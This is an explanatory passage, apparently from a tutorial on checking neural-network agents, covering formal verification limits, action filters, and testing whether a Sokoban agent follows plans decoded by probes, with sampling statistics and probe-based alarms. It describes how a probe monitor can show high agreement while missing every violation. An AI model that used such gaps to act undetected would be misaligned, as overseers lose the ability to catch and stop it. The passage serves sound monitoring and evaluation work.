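Some requirements cannot be stated as a formula over the input. For example, a verifier cannot prove that a VIN avoids every steep slope in photographs of Mars, because nobody can define mathematically which photographs contain one, though it might prove that a small change in brightness doesn't alter the route across one photograph. If the robot has a reliable map of obstacles, a designer can instead put a simple filter between the network and the wheels to block any move into a known obstacle. The filter is easy to verify, but it may leave the robot standing still.

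### Testing plans decoded by probes

A plan decoded by probes, such as the arrows in Sokoban, has no methods to check it against, and the probe itself may be wrong. The observer can check whether the decoded route meets the requirement, but has to test separately whether the agent follows it:

1. Fix the probe, the requirement and the rule for what counts as a match before collecting the test episodes.
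2. At a chosen step, decode the plan and record whether it meets the requirement.
3. Let the agent act, and record whether its behaviour matches the plan and meets the requirement.
4. Count matches and violations by episode, because steps within an episode are not independent.

If 299 episodes contain no mismatch, the observer can be 95% confident that mismatches occur in fewer than 1% of episodes of the same kind. If every decoded plan in those episodes also met the requirement, a violation could occur only with a mismatch, so the same 1% limit applies to violations.

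This result is statistical, so more episodes can lower the limit but can't turn it into a proof. A parser, by contrast, accepts a plan only after finding a derivation and rejects one only after ruling out every derivation. The probe test covers only a sample of situations, so it provides no limit for larger levels, new wall arrangements or an agent that has been trained further.

The rate of agreement can also be high when the probe misses every violation. Suppose an agent breaks the requirement in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and the probe decodes an acceptable plan in all 1,000. If the agent follows the decoded plan in the other 990, the agreement is 99%, but the decoded plans predicted none of the violations. The observer should therefore report how many violations the decoded plans predicted, and include enough difficult episodes to measure this.

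Interventions like those in Sokoban can strengthen the case that the agent uses the decoded plan, but they test only a sample of levels.

A probe can be useful as an alarm even without a proof. In Sokoban, a probe that decodes a push into the wrong corner several moves ahead gives an observer time to stop the agent. The observer has to set a confidence threshold for the alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad pushes but stops the agent more often when its plan was sound.
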